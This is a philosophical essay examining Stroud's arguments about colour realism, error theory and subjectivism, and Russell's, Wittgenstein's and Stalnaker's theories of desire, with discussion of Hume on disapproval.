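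Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that Davidson's argument shows only what would be the case if there were an omniscient interpreter. To learn anything about Kurt as he actually is, we would have to know that there is one, or that adding one would change neither Kurt's beliefs nor the facts. A defender of Davidson can say that the interpreter need not exist, as long as she could interpret Kurt without changing anything. But then we need a reason to think that her method would work on him. If most of Kurt's beliefs were false, a method that assumes agreement might give the wrong results, and an omniscient being would know that it had. Davidson can rule this out by holding that whatever someone believes is what such a method would find. His argument then depends mainly on that assumption, and he hardly needs an omniscient interpreter.

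Stroud rejects the assumption, because he takes the conditions of interpretation to be conditions on something people do. He also thinks that a proof that our beliefs are mostly true would support the subjectivism it was meant to rule out. Suppose someone proved that most of our beliefs about colour must be true. We would want to know how that could be, since believing something doesn't usually make it so. Immanuel Kant faced the same question about thought in general. His answer, *transcendental idealism*, was that the world must conform to certain ways in which we think and perceive because our thinking and perceiving partly constitute the world we know. The corresponding explanation for colour is that for things to be coloured is just for people largely to agree about their colours. For Stroud, this is subjectivism again, because it makes colours depend on us.

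This worry seems too strong, because something other than idealism could explain a guarantee of truth. A plaster cast of a key is bound to match the key, even though the key doesn't depend on the cast. Similarly, if a belief is about whatever in the world regularly causes it, beliefs will tend to match the world because the world shapes them. Davidson had something like this in mind, and Stroud acknowledges that Davidson made no appeal to idealism. But this explanation relies on the dependence thesis, a claim about what gives beliefs their content, and that thesis doesn't follow just from what interpreters have to do. So Stroud is right that agreement between interpreters doesn't guarantee truth, even if he is wrong about what would follow if something else did.

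### Moore's paradox

Stroud himself holds that subjectivism about colour may be true even though nobody can consistently come to believe it, and he offers Moore's paradox as a parallel. When Ruth says, "I believe it is raining but it isn't," she expresses the belief that it is not raining, which conflicts with the belief she has just claimed to have. Stroud thinks there is a similar conflict when someone says, "People believe objects are coloured but they aren't," because reporting that belief already commits her to there being coloured things.

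However, the two sentences differ. Piet can say of Ruth, "She believes it is raining but it isn't," and Ruth can say tomorrow that she believed it was raining but it wasn't, without either remark sounding odd. In the case of colour, if Stroud is right, changing the speaker or the time would not remove the conflict, because anyone who understood the report would have the same commitment. The conflict in Ruth's case also comes from what it is to assert something, which hardly anyone disputes, while the conflict in the case of colour comes from the commitment thesis, which Stroud's critics reject. So the comparison explains what sort of conclusion Stroud is drawing, but gives no further reason to accept it.

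It does help him with another difficulty. Stroud says that our beliefs about colour might all be false, which can look like the very thought he says no one can have. But Ruth can consider the possibility that she believes it is raining when it isn't, as long as she doesn't assert it. In the same way, people who believe that grass is green can imagine a colourless world whose inhabitants believe in colours. They can understand those inhabitants' beliefs because they have beliefs about colour themselves. On Stroud's view, the difficulty arises only if someone adds that the colourless world is ours.

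### Whether Stroud can stop there

Stroud does not conclude that colours or values are objective. He thinks people draw that conclusion because they assume that anything we believe must come either from the world or from us. In his view, we cannot get a satisfactory understanding of ourselves in those terms, and we cannot easily give up wanting one. Levine, in *February Pick*, similarly explains the "dissatisfaction" in the title of Stroud's last book by saying that we may be too involved in some of our beliefs, such as those about causes, necessity and value, to stand back and assess them.

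Byrne is puzzled that Stroud says lemons are yellow and that we know objects are coloured, yet advises us to resist concluding that objects really are coloured. Byrne suggests that Stroud may be asking the everyday question of whether objects are coloured, but with a much higher standard of proof. He doubts that Stroud means this, because only someone with too much faith in philosophy would be disappointed to find no incontrovertible proof that lemons are yellow.

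Bill Brewer thinks that Stroud concludes either too much or too little, and he traces part of the trouble to a distinction at the start of Stroud's book. On this distinction, a belief can correspond to the facts simply by being true, or in the further sense that the feature it mentions belongs to reality as a metaphysician understands it. Brewer is suspicious of the distinction. If there is no further sense, someone who grants that it is true that lemons are yellow has nothing left to be undecided about.

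Broackes makes the same point about knowledge. He compares Stroud with Rudolf Carnap, who held that experience could never settle whether materialism or idealism was correct. We can know that there is a fallen tree in the garden whichever of them we prefer. Carnap inferred that the dispute was not real, while Stroud thinks that it is real but that we cannot settle it. Broackes replies that the metaphysical question can't be separated so neatly from the everyday one. If we had no right to tell a metaphysician whether things are coloured, it is hard to see how we could keep the right to say so in the greengrocer's. He thinks that we can argue about what is real using the concepts and evidence we already have, and conclude in this way that things are coloured.

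Stroud can answer part of this. His view does not give anyone a reason to doubt that lemons are yellow. He thinks we lack a way of testing all our beliefs about colour at once without relying on any of them. If the commitment thesis is true, we do lack such a test, but we don't normally refuse to say that something is so because we can't test it in one particular way. A person who has only ever checked her eyesight by looking at things can still say what is in front of her. Byrne, Brewer and Broackes therefore seem right that if Stroud grants that we know objects are coloured, he should say that they are.

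Even so, we might still want to understand how colour fits into the rest of reality, and A. W. Moore (not the Moore of the paradox) thinks we could do this without unmasking anything. In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, he suggests that we might show that every fact can be conveyed from no point of view. He uses time as his model. Someone who says "It is humid today" speaks from a particular day, but Moore thinks a complete history of the world with no "today" or "yesterday" in it could still convey what makes the remark true. A description without colour words might do the same for "Lemons are yellow". Colour would then be unreal in one sense, but lemons would still be yellow, and nobody would have to give up any ordinary belief about colour.

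Moore anticipates the objection that someone who knew only the physical facts would not know whether anyone was thinking or feeling anything. He replies that someone who knew only the history, with no day marked as today, would not know what is happening now, even though the history conveys it. He does not argue in the essay that every fact can be conveyed this way, and he assumes, as Stroud does not, that colour is a matter of point of view. If he is right, the commitment thesis is no obstacle to this kind of inquiry, since the inquirer can keep believing that lemons are yellow while she carries it out. She may even have to, because Moore accepts that talk of conveying facts belongs to an interpreter's point of view, and an interpreter who did not know what yellow was could read the whole description without realising that it was about the colour of lemons.

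## Seeing colours in a world said to have none

According to the *colour error theory*, nothing is coloured, although people see things as coloured and believe that they are. Galileo held a similar view. He thought that tastes, smells and colours, considered as features of objects, were mere names, and that they would vanish without animals to perceive them. Boghossian and Velleman side with him in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*. On their view, grass that looks green appears to have an intrinsic quality that it lacks.

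An error theorist about colour can still tell a child that grass is green. Boghossian and Velleman distinguish the claim that a thing is red if and only if it appears red under standard conditions from the claim that it is *to be described as* red if and only if it appears that way under those conditions. They suspect that only the second is strictly true. It could rest on a convention, which they think may be justified even if all colour experience is false.

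Many colour scientists at least partly accept this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colour, some deny that objects are coloured and many others place colours in the perceiver. Authoritative texts often define hue and brightness as attributes of visual sensations. But if "yellow" is a word for a kind of sensation, it is unclear what people believe about a lemon when they believe it is yellow. Stroud therefore argues separately about the case in which "yellow" means the same in "Jones sees yellow" as in "lemons are yellow" and the case in which its meaning differs.

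### Saying which property yellow is

Suppose that "yellow" has only one meaning. Hana, an error theorist, says that Jones sees a lemon as yellow and that he is mistaken. Stroud objects that Hana cannot say which property Jones mistakenly sees the lemon as having, so she cannot identify the perception she wants to explain away.

Hana can't say it is the property yellow things have, because she thinks there are no yellow things. She might say it is the property people attribute to the things they believe to be yellow. But people attribute many properties to those things, such as taking up space. She could narrow this down to the property people attribute to a thing *in* believing it to be yellow. That is correct, but it helps only someone who already knows what those people believe.

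She could also point at a lemon and say "that property". Stroud, following Wittgenstein, thinks pointing succeeds only if we already have some idea of what we are pointing at, since a finger pointed at a lemon's colour also points at its shape. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who defends the view that colours depend on perceivers, doubts this general claim about pointing. But he agrees that pointing won't help Hana, because it is hard to see how she could point to a property while holding that nothing has it.

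### Yellow as a power to look yellow

A more promising idea explains yellow by its effect on us. On the *dispositional theory*, to be yellow is to be disposed to produce perceptions of yellow, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even while it is dry. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities*, argue that such theories, which go back to the seventeenth century, often owe their appeal to a mistaken picture of perception. The dispositional theory is not an error theory, since its supporters agree that lemons are yellow. As Byrne points out against Stroud, they can therefore accept the commitment thesis. But their definition of "yellow" uses the word "yellow".

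The definition is that yellow is the disposition to look yellow to normal people in good light. Write Y for yellow, and D(…) for the property of being disposed to look, to such people in such light, as if it had the property in the brackets. Then:

Y = D(Y)

Since Y and D(Y) are supposed to be the same property, we can put D(Y) in place of the Y on the right, and then do it again:

Y = D(D(Y))

Y = D(D(D(Y)))

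The second line means that a lemon is yellow if it is disposed to look disposed to look yellow. However often we substitute, a Y remains in the innermost brackets. If B is blue, the theory also implies B = D(B), which expands in the same way. The definition therefore never specifies how yellow differs from blue.

Defenders of the theory reply that a circular definition can be true and even informative. Nobody could learn what courage is from its definition as a disposition to act courageously, but they could learn that it is a disposition. Boghossian and Velleman accept this about courage but think that colour is different, because "yellow" recurs inside a description of what an experience represents. If someone asks who Sam is, "the father of Sam's children" isn't much help but could be true, whereas "the father of Sam's father" could not be. Similarly, they argue, the dispositional theory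 would require what an experience of yellow represents to contain itself as one of its own parts. A lemon could look yellow and not blue only by looking disposed to look yellow and not blue, and so on without end, so nobody could see what colour it was.

One reply is to deny that colours look like dispositions. When someone smells gas, she smells a sulphur compound that the supplier has added, but it needn't smell to her *like* a sulphur compound. Yellow could likewise be a disposition without looking like one. This fits Boghossian and Velleman's own observation that when we switch on the light in a dark room, the colours seem to have been there all along. It also means that nobody has to work through the definition to see a lemon's colour. But defenders of the theory then need another account of what makes an experience a perception of yellow, which the theory was supposed to help provide.

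The other way to avoid circularity is to distinguish the property we see from the property we ascribe to objects. Christopher Peacocke supposes that parts of a person's visual field have qualities of their own, which he writes with a prime mark. On this view, a lemon is yellow if it is disposed to appear in a yellow′ part of the visual field. Yellow and yellow′ are different properties, so the definition is not circular.

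### Lemons that might have looked blue

Stroud objects to dispositional theories that identify the sensations independently in this way. Lemons would look ovoid to normal people in good light, but nobody concludes that being ovoid depends on us. To treat colour differently, the dispositionalist has to say that being yellow is necessarily linked to producing certain sensations. Stroud thinks it isn't, because people might have been built so that ripe lemons gave them the sensations that blueberries give us, and lemons would still have been yellow.

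Cohen replies that a dispositionalist will describe that situation differently, as one in which lemons are blue. Stroud says that this assumes the theory in order to defend it. But Stroud assumes that the theory is false when he describes the lemons as still yellow, so the example doesn't support either side.

A dispositionalist could also accept Stroud's description by tying yellow to the sensations of people as they actually are. The lemons would then stay yellow however people might have changed. This would also help with an objection Nagel makes in the London Review of Books, that if gold is yellow now, it would have been yellow even if nature had never allowed for creatures with vision. On the revised theory, gold would still have been yellow, because it would still have had what makes it look yellow to us.

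Cohen thinks there is independent evidence that colours depend on perceivers. A square tile can look oblong from one side, but we can settle its shape by measuring it. When two people with normal vision disagree about whether a green is slightly bluish, we have no comparable way to settle who is right. Industrial colour standards are averages chosen for particular purposes, and most people's colour vision differs from those averages. Stroud replies that it is an exaggeration to say people see very different colours, at least for words as broad as "yellow" and "red". Cohen points to measured differences in the wavelength people pick out as green with no trace of yellow or blue.

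These differences support Cohen's view better for precise shades than for yellow in general, since almost everyone sorts lemons from blueberries the same way. They also don't solve the problem of the circular definition.

### Colours in the mind's eye

Boghossian and Velleman agree with Peacocke that the visual field has qualities of its own. One of their reasons is that if you press the side of one eyeball, you see a line of print twice, but the page doesn't seem to have two such lines. The doubling must therefore belong to the visual field and not to what the experience represents. But they reject the rest of his theory. If we saw yellow′ in the visual field and a different, dispositional yellow in the lemon, they say, yellow′ would seem to float in front of the lemon like a veil. In fact, we see the quality as belonging to the lemon itself, and since lemons have no such quality, they conclude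 that vision is mistaken.

Hana can therefore answer Stroud that yellow does have instances, in her own visual field and in Jones's, and that Jones's mistake is to see it on the lemon. She would then satisfy the commitment thesis, at least as worded, because she believes that something is yellow. Stroud insists on a nonpsychological fact, and a yellow patch in a visual field is hardly that. But he insisted on it because he thought she would otherwise have no way to say what yellow is.

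His main objection here is that colour words would then be ambiguous, and perception would no longer give us reasons for our beliefs. If "yellow" stands for a feature of sensations in "Jones sees yellow" and for something else in "the lemon is yellow", Jones would be relying on two meanings of the word when he inferred the second from the first. Cohen answers that an error theorist can admit that Jones's inference is bad and explain why people find it natural. Boghossian and Velleman have less need to admit this, because on their view the quality in the visual field is the same one the lemon appears to have. They point out that anyone who can recognise a red fire hydrant can name the colour of the spots seen after a camera flash, without learning a second sense of "red".

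Stroud also doubts that Hana could pick out a quality of her own sensations by attending to it and thinking "this one". Pointing inwards seems no clearer to him than pointing at the lemon. Cohen thinks pointing inwards is more defensible, because the error theorist accepts that sensations exist. That seems right, but Hana's answer also requires her to believe that a lemon can look to have a quality that only parts of a visual field ever have. Nagel thinks that yellow, if it exists at all, is a property of physical objects. Many philosophers also don't believe in visual fields with colours of their own, and an error theorist who agrees with them needs a different reply.

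### The colour that lemons appear to have

Byrne's reply does not use visual fields. Hana can say that yellow is the colour lemons appear to have. A ripe lemon appears to have only one colour, so this description picks out a single property, and she can use it without believing that lemons have that property. Future Based attributes a similar view to Paul Boghossian, whose *Seeking The Real* (2002) critically discusses Stroud's claim that we could never rationally conclude that the world is colourless. On this account of Boghossian's view, we need only understand how things look to other people.

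Byrne's reply is strong because a realist seems to have no better answer. The realist says that yellow is the colour of lemons, and she knows which colour that is because she has seen some. Hana has seen them too, and giving up her belief hasn't changed how they look. Similarly, when two equal lines are drawn with arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other, one line still looks longer even after we have measured both.

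Stroud could answer that Hana is not entitled to use the words "colour" and "appears". To understand what it is for a lemon to appear coloured, she must know what it would be for it to *be* coloured, and she learned this by joining other people in calling things yellow and believing that they were. We can then imagine a child whose parents are both error theorists. They teach her the convention that Boghossian and Velleman describe. When a yellow lamp leads her to call a white wall yellow, they correct her, as other parents would. She learns which things to describe as yellow and which merely look yellow in odd lighting.

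If Stroud says that this family believes in yellow things because they treat lemons as yellow in everything they do, then the belief he requires is hardly more than skill with a convention, and an error theorist can have that. If he says that they don't believe in yellow things, he needs to explain what the child has failed to understand. So Byrne's reply seems to rebut the charge that Hana can't say which property she means, but it doesn't explain how anything could appear to have a property that nothing has ever had.

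Anyone who tries to settle which colours are in dispute faces the same difficulty. In a later paper, Boghossian and Velleman ask how people can debate the nature of colour properties before they have agreed which properties those are. If people had to take a side in order to identify the properties, realists would be no better able to begin the debate than Hana.

### An illusion everyone shares

Nagel argues in the London Review of Books that all our perceptions of colour might be a natural illusion, common to everyone with normal sight. Reflected light would regularly produce this illusion, which would help us recognise and sort things. We already see colours in a rainbow, where there is no coloured object. Nagel admits that ordinary illusions don't settle the matter, because they involve properties that other things really have. For example, two equal lines in a drawing can look unequal,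 but other lines really do differ in length. If all colour were an illusion, nothing would ever have been yellow or blue, yet the illusion of yellow would still have to differ from the illusion of blue.

He takes the possibility seriously because the unmasking explanation of why lemons look yellow refers only to their physical properties. If lemons are yellow, their being yellow should explain why they look yellow. But yellow as we see it seems to be something more than those properties. If it is, it doesn't explain how lemons look, and Nagel concludes that it is an illusion.

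A lemon, a canary and a school bus may reflect light differently and still all look yellow. "They look yellow because they are yellow" covers all three, whereas a physical explanation might have to treat each one separately. Cohen raises a similar worry about whether physics can replace explanations in terms of colour. Nagel could reply that the general statement only summarises the separate physical explanations and adds no cause. He isn't obviously wrong, but he would need to argue that yellow can't explain anything unless it adds a cause of its own.

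Nagel thinks we can identify the illusion, in ourselves and in other people, because it occurs in similar circumstances. Stroud's best answer is that we can learn from the circumstances when people have an illusion, but not what it is an illusion of. Suppose everyone living in a valley has a strange experience at dusk that visitors never share and nobody can put into words. A visitor could predict when it would happen and still have no idea what the residents seemed to see.

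But Hana is one of the villagers, and lemons look yellow to her too, so she needs the circumstances only to match Jones's experience with her own. To rule this out, Stroud has to rely on his claim, which he doesn't fully defend, that nobody learns what kind of perception she is having just by having it. Nagel's possibility survives the objection, but Nagel hasn't explained how experience comes to be of a property that has no instances, and an error theorist should want an explanation.

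Philosophers still disagree about what such an explanation could look like. Weger's *Is Representationalism Committed to Colour Physicalism* discusses the view that what an experience is like is a matter of what it represents. An error theorist who holds this view has to say that a lemon looks as it does to us because our experience represents a property nothing has. She then needs to explain how our experience came to represent that property and not another. She could avoid this by agreeing that colours are physical properties, but then she would no longer be an error theorist.

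### Colours as physical properties

Byrne complains that Stroud passes over this view. George Hornby, a reader in Bournemouth, made a similar complaint in a letter to the London Review of Books after Nagel's review appeared, writing that Nagel and Stroud had both overlooked that "yellow" is defined by a range of frequencies of light. But a lemon is not a frequency of light, and a television screen can look yellow while it gives off only red, green and blue light. Philosophers usually defend a more careful version, on which an object's colour is a way of reflecting light. On that version, lemons are yellow and their colour helps to explain why they look yellow, which rules out the unmasking explanation from the start.

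Boghossian and Velleman object that we can tell just by looking whether two things appear to have the same colour. If colours were ways of reflecting light, they argue, we would first need to find out what normally causes our experiences. This objection seems only half right. If two lemons give me the same sort of experience, and each sort of experience represents whatever normally causes it, then both lemons must appear to have the same property, and I can know this without finding out what the property is. But if a lemon and a lime give me different sorts of experience, I can't be sure in this way that they appear to have different properties, because both sorts might normally have the same cause. A physicalist has to rule that out by some means other than looking at the fruit.

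Stroud could reply that nobody can discover that yellow is a way of reflecting light without already knowing which property yellow is. Physicalists can agree. In their reply to commentators on "Color realism and color science", Byrne and Hilbert (2003) say that conceptual analysis will never give us a description of redness from which, together with the empirical facts, we could work out which reflectance it is. So they can accept Stroud's claim that we cannot build the idea of a colour from other ideas, and still hold that colours are physical. The omission does little to weaken Stroud's case against error theorists, but it matters more for his reluctance to say that colours are real, because physicalism would let us say so without supposing that the world conforms to our minds.

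In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston (1992) helps explain why neither the physicalist nor the error theorist looks obviously wrong. We have many beliefs about colour, and for Johnston the real issue is how many of them must be true for anything to count as coloured. If every belief that anyone could reasonably count as central must be true, perhaps nothing is yellow, but if we require fewer, lemons may well be.

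Hana might use this to answer Stroud. She could believe that lemons are yellow in the less demanding sense, rely on that belief to interpret Jones, and deny that anything is yellow in the stricter sense. Stroud should then ask which sense Jones's belief involves. If it is the less demanding one, Jones is right and there is nothing to unmask. If it is the stricter one, Hana can use her belief about lemons only to predict when Jones is likely to have his belief, and she still needs to know what he believes.

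### An ascriber who has never seen colours

The remaining objection is that Stroud asks too much of someone who reports another person's belief. Cohen observes that most of us could report some of Einstein's beliefs about baseball and know what would make them true. We can also report some of his beliefs about spacetime without knowing what would make them true. Cohen says Stroud needs to argue that beliefs about colour are like the beliefs about baseball.

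Stroud can partly answer this. Hana reports that people believe in colours, but she also says that they are wrong, and she thinks physics gives her grounds to say so. Someone with a hazy idea of what Einstein thought about spacetime could repeat a physicist's verdict that he was mistaken, but could hardly reach that verdict herself. To argue, as Nagel does, that yellow is something over and above a lemon's physical properties, Hana has to know what yellow would be. So Cohen's point makes it easier to report beliefs about colour, but not to argue that they are all false.

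Schumacher (2007), in *Do we have to be Realists about Colour*, defends the stronger claim that we can acknowledge people's belief in colours without accepting that colours exist. According to Future Based, he argues that we can explain colour words well enough for a blind person who has never seen colours to grasp what would make it true that something is yellow, and that if she can learn this, an error theorist can too.

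Suppose Nora has been blind from birth. She knows from other people that lemons and canaries are yellow, that orange lies between yellow and red, and that white things look yellow under a yellow lamp. When her brother buys a white scarf in a shop with yellow lighting, she correctly works out that he thinks it is yellow. At most, her success shows that someone can ascribe beliefs about colour without having seen colours. The commitment thesis is about what the ascriber believes, and Nora believes that lemons are yellow.

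Testing that thesis requires a case in which Nora gives up her belief in colours, as Leah gave up the belief that some foods are unclean. Suppose a recording of Galileo's argument convinces Nora that nothing is coloured. When her brother buys another scarf in the same shop the next morning, she works out what he believes about the scarf as easily as before.

Stroud might say that Nora never really understood her brother's belief, and only borrowed her colour words from people who can see. Philosophers who accept a view called Revelation would support him. They hold that seeing yellow tells us everything there is to know about what yellow is in itself, so Nora would be missing the most important part. But then she lacks the experience of seeing colours, which Hana has had all her life. If Nora does understand her brother's belief, someone can understand beliefs about colour while thinking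 that nothing is coloured. If she doesn't, it is because she lacks that experience, which gives us no reason to think that Hana fails to understand Jones.

Stroud can still appeal to his requirement that anyone who understands the belief must be able to judge that a lemon is yellow. Nora can't make that judgement by looking, though she could make it by taking someone's word for it. Hana can make it by looking, and she would fail to understand Jones only if rejecting all such judgements destroyed her ability to make them. Stroud gives no reason to think it would.

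## Wants and value judgements

A father who doesn't know whether his screaming baby wants milk, sleep or a dry nappy can still refer to what she wants as "whatever will stop the screaming". If we could identify every want like this, by its effects on behaviour, we could say which want someone has without naming what it is for, and the specification thesis would fail for wants.

### Whatever ends the restlessness

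Bertrand Russell built a theory of desire on this idea in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He says common sense treats "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" as expressing two attitudes towards the same content, an image of rain. On that view, someone who hopes for rain imagines it, has a special feeling towards it, and becomes restless as a result. Russell thinks the restlessness comes first. Discomfort makes a creature move, and the creature may not know what will relieve it.

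Part of Russell's evidence comes from animals. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the chicks it will feed there, yet it does each step at the right time. The rest comes from people who are wrong about what they want. Supporters of harsh punishment say they want to reform criminals. Russell thinks many of them have an impulse to hurt people they hate, and believe that punishment reforms criminals because this belief lets them act on the impulse. An observer who watches what such people's actions bring about may know what they want better than they do.

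His definitions are roughly these:

- A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it.
- The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of rest.
- An animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts.

Russell defines discomfort by its effects too. A sensation is uncomfortable if it prompts movements that tend to end it. These definitions don't involve a thought about an object. For Russell, a desire is conscious if the creature also has a true belief about what will bring it rest, but beliefs about this are often false, because only experience can show what will end a discomfort. In his example, a man whose lover has jilted him wants revenge but is too proud to admit it. He decides that he wants to travel round the world, and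 the East disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her too, and the tropical islands suddenly seem much more beautiful.

### The punch and the pear

Ludwig Wittgenstein criticised this kind of theory in *Philosophical Remarks* and several other works. *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (Baumann 2020) discusses Wittgenstein's best-known objection. Suppose I want an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so hard that I lose my appetite. The punch ended my restlessness, so Russell's theory seems to imply that I wanted the punch.

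Russell could reply that reaching for a fruit bowl doesn't tend to cause punches, and that the punch interrupted my behaviour-cycle without completing it. Baumann thinks Russell can also require the relief to be pleasant and to come from the creature's own behaviour, so a falling branch that happens to scratch my itchy elbow doesn't count. But Baumann doubts that Russell is entitled to call the punch an accident. To know which events interrupt a cycle, we have to know where the cycle was heading, and Russell wanted to learn that from where it ends. Suppose a cat waits at a mouse hole, chases a moth and then settles down at another hole. Her movements alone don't show whether she has finished one long cycle or abandoned one and finished another.

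Wittgenstein's other example, in which a person wishes for an apple and a pear satisfies her, is harder for Russell. Her wish doesn't end by accident. She goes to the kitchen, finds only pears, eats one with pleasure and sits down again. Russell has to say that she really wanted a pear, or just some fruit, and was mistaken about the apple. Sometimes that would be right, as it may be for the jilted man. But if she had asked her son for an apple and he had brought her a pear, he would not have brought what she asked for, however much she enjoyed it.

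Baumann concludes that we need to distinguish three things. A want can cease, as when someone gives up hope of getting spaghetti carbonara today. The person can be satisfied, which means roughly that she feels pleased or relieved. Or the want can be fulfilled, which happens when what she wanted comes about. Someone who gets the ham sandwich she wanted may still be hungry, and a cheese sandwich might have pleased her more. The object of a want is what fulfils it, whereas Russell's theory describes what satisfies the person.

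Baumann proposes that rational people who believe they want something also believe that getting it would be satisfying. His reason is that "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me in any way" sounds almost as odd as Moore's sentence about the rain. The proposal seems too strong if it means that they expect to feel satisfied, since a woman can want a forest to survive for centuries after her death. Heal allows for such cases in *Mind and Value*, where things go well from a creature's point of view when what matters to it comes about, even if the creature never finds out. Understanding satisfaction this way makes Baumann's proposal more plausible, but only because it brings satisfaction much closer to fulfilment.

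### How a wish is connected with what fulfils it

Ruth needs experience to learn whether rain will cheer her up, but she doesn't need it to learn that rain would fulfil her wish for rain. Wittgenstein explains this by saying that a wish and its fulfilment are connected in language. Crane's *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation* sets out Wittgenstein's main example. A man expecting a visitor paces up and down and looks at the clock. Later the door opens and someone walks in. The two scenes have nothing in common. But if the man says "I expect he'll come in", the words "he'll come in" also describe what happens at the door.

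For wishes, the rule is this, where *p* stands for any sentence:

the wish that *p* = the wish that would be fulfilled if *p*

Wittgenstein takes this to be a rule for using words, not a discovered link between a state of mind and an event. The rule removes the temptation to think that a wish must contain the thing wished for. Someone who sees a man pointing a gun may expect a bang, but the expectation doesn't already contain a faint bang.

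Crane objects that the rule leaves out too much. Suppose Ruth expects the postman to bring her letters, and doesn't know that the local parson has taken a second job as a postman. When the parson comes up the path with a mailbag, he fulfils her expectation, although she didn't expect the parson. We can't learn this from the rule. A defender of Wittgenstein could answer that the rule gives the condition for fulfilment, and that we find out in the ordinary way that the parson meets it. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer Crane's more general complaint that a rule about words can't be all there is to say about how thoughts concern the world. The rule applies equally to a wish for rain and a wish for snow, so it can't explain what makes Ruth's restlessness one and not the other, a question Russell at least had an answer to.

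Under the rule, we describe a wish in the words we would use for its fulfilment, which is very close to the specification thesis. The rule doesn't support the commitment thesis, because Ilse, who thinks rain is an invention of old novels, can apply it to Ruth's wish as well as anyone.

### What an action would bring about

Lauria and Deonna (2017) write in *The Nature of Desire* that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that a desire is essentially a state that moves people to act. They include Robert Stalnaker, who held in 1984 that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The woman in the kitchen goes to the fruit bowl because she believes there are apples in it. If she were right, going there would get her an apple, so an apple is what she wants, even though she finds a pear and enjoys it. The definition also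 doesn't imply that she wants to be punched, because nothing she believes makes going to the bowl a way of getting punched.

The definition needs adjustment. Suppose a man drives to see his mother, knowing that the drive will use petrol. If his beliefs are true, his action will bring about both a visit and the loss of some petrol, but he doesn't want to lose petrol. We can reply that he would take a car that used none if he believed he had one. But then we have to suppose that his wants would stay the same while his beliefs changed, and we were trying to find out what his wants are.

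This is part of a wider circularity, because Stalnaker defines wants and beliefs in terms of each other. On his definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's wants if it were true. Suppose Emil opens the left-hand cupboard. Perhaps he wants tea and believes the tea is there, or wants coffee and believes the coffee is there. Both explanations fit the definitions. If he then pours himself tea and drinks it happily, we can still say either that he wanted tea and believes he has it, or that he wanted coffee and believes he has that. However long we watch him, we can swap tea and coffee throughout his wants and beliefs, and the definitions will fit his actions just as well.

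Nobody would take the second explanation seriously if Emil could smell the tea. But rejecting it for that reason relies on what usually causes his beliefs, which the definitions leave out. We could say that his beliefs are about tea because tea produces them, which would bring in the dependence thesis. Or we could follow Davidson and assume that Emil is mostly right about what is in his cup, but that requires us to have our own beliefs about what is in it. Despite the circle, Stalnaker's definitions may correctly describe how wants and beliefs fit together, but they can't tell us from behaviour alone what either is about.

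Some wants also seem impossible to capture with any definition that relies on action. Baumann raises this problem for Russell, citing the wish to travel to Paris from far away in ten minutes at little cost, and desires about the past. Desires about the past are a problem for Stalnaker too. If someone wishes that her grandfather had survived the war, no action would bring this about, even if all her beliefs were true. Or suppose a patient believes that he is seriously ill and wants to be wrong. If all his beliefs were true, he would not be wrong, so nothing he did could get him what he wants. We can still easily say what these people want by using a sentence about the grandfather or the illness.

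A father can refer to what his baby wants before he knows what it is, but to tell her mother what it is, he has to say "milk". Russell and Stalnaker also have to name the object when they apply their theories, since the result that ends a behaviour-cycle, for Russell, or that an action would bring about, for Stalnaker, is something like food. They disagree with Wittgenstein about what connects a want with its object, but none of the three shows how to say what a want is for without mentioning that object.

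### Wants that already involve values

Stroud points out that some people prefer that virtue be rewarded, or oppose the unjust acts of their own government. We can't say what they want without using words like "virtue" and "unjust", so we can't use these wants to explain what it is to value something. Many other wants are for things that are neither good nor bad, such as apples and rain, and these seem to give an advantage to people who think that morality comes down to what we want.

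A subjectivist could set those wants aside and begin with simpler ones, but whether simple wants are free of evaluation depends on what wanting is. Lauria and Deonna contrast the view that desires are motives with an older view, dating back at least to Aristotle, that to desire something is to see it as good in some way. On the older view, even wanting to swim in a river involves an evaluation, so the subjectivist's explanation of "good" in terms of what people want is circular.

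The older view seems less plausible for the screaming baby. She may want milk, but it is hard to believe that she thinks anything is good. Supporters of the view could say that milk looks good to her before she has any idea of goodness, but they would then need to explain how its looking good to her differs from her just being drawn to it. So there are probably some wants that the subjectivist can use to explain value judgements. Stroud replies that it is unclear how far a human agent could have only wants of this kind, and in any case the subjectivist still has to explain disapproval in terms of them.

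### What makes a feeling disapproval

On the version of Hume's view that Stroud thinks serves subjectivism best, people who call a murder vicious have a feeling when they think about it, and mistakenly treat something they feel as a property of the murder. Stroud says that people ascribe to the murder at most what their feeling is a feeling *of*, since nobody thinks that the murder itself feels uneasy. For colour, Hume could say that this is greenness, but for the murder it would have to be something like badness, and he would have to explain what makes a feeling a feeling of badness.

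Stroud argues that Hume has no good explanation of which feeling is involved in judging that something is bad. If Hume calls the feeling unpleasant, it could just as well be the effect of eating a bad oyster. If he says that the feeling includes the thought that something is bad, he has used the thought he was supposed to explain. Defining "wrong" as "such that people would have a certain feeling about it" doesn't help, because we won't understand the definition until we know which feeling is meant.

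Disapproval seems to involve more than a feeling with its own special quality. Suppose a drug gave a man exactly that feeling whenever he saw a red umbrella, though he saw nothing wrong with red umbrellas. He would probably report a strange side effect to his doctor, and it would be odd to say that he disapproved of the umbrellas. But Stroud shouldn't claim that disapproving of something requires *believing* that it is bad. Leah no longer thinks any food is unclean, yet she may still feel the old reluctance when someone offers her a forbidden dish. Her feeling seems to present the food as unclean even though she rejects that thought. Stroud's objection to Hume needs only the weaker claim that the thought is somehow part of the feeling.

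Heal discusses a similar problem for philosophers who think that the world contains no values. They usually explain talk of value in terms of psychological states, which they take to be ordinary natural facts. But some philosophers hold that psychological concepts are normative. For example, they say that people ought to believe only what is true. If so, the explanation might rely on what it was meant to explain.

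She suggests two ways to avoid this. The "ought" might be like the one in the rule that people ought to wear dark clothes to funerals, which someone can acknowledge without caring about it. Or it might be like the advice to keep sharp edges away from your skin. We follow that advice because we don't want to be cut, and it doesn't make "sharp" a normative word. Both suggestions concern norms for having a state such as belief. They don't resolve Stroud's difficulty, which is that an evaluation seems to be part of what the disapproving person thinks.

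### Value judgements as plans

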